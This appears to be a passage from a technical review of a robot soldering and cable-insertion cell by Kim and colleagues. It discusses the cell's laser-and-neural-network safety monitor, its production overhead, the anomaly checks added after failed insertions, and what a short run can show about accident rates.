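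The analysis covers only blunt contact, although one arm carries a soldering iron. A hot iron can burn someone after the robot has stopped, so stopping is not a complete fallback for this tool. A guard around the tip would protect people better than a faster monitor.

The learned controllers relied on cameras, while the safety monitor used a laser scanner and a neural network that checked for foreign objects ten times a second. The robot stopped if the monitor detected something in the working area and slowed down if it detected something in a surrounding zone 0.3 to 0.6 m wide. A person moving at 1.6 m/s crosses the narrowest part of that zone in 0.19 seconds, less than two monitoring cycles. The network learned to detect intruders from simulated boxes, and its real training recordings contained no people, so a certifier would want to know how often it misses a real hand. Kim and colleagues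 describe the monitor as a research prototype and do not claim certification.

In a replay of recorded work, this monitor added an estimated 9% to production time. Stopping whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table added 23%.

After the run, the researchers added checks for eight anomalies, each with its own response. In both failed insertions, the cable had caught on the edge of its hole, snapped in and vibrated. It was fully inserted for an instant, so the success detector ended the step too early. The new check requires the success signal to last for half a second. In tests of 60 trials per anomaly, detection rates ranged from 78% for failed solder joints to 100% for several other anomalies. Most of these checks protect the product rather than people, but the method would be the same for a safety premise.

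The run provides little evidence about rare accidents. Even if nobody was hurt, 5 hours and 10 minutes would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above 0.58 accidents per hour. A safety case for this cell would have to rely on measured speeds, energies, heights and detection rates, which are feasible to measure because the task is so narrow. Much of the software design carried over when Kim and colleagues also used it to brush sauce onto pieces of chicken, but the safety case would need new measurements for that cell's tools, objects and motions.
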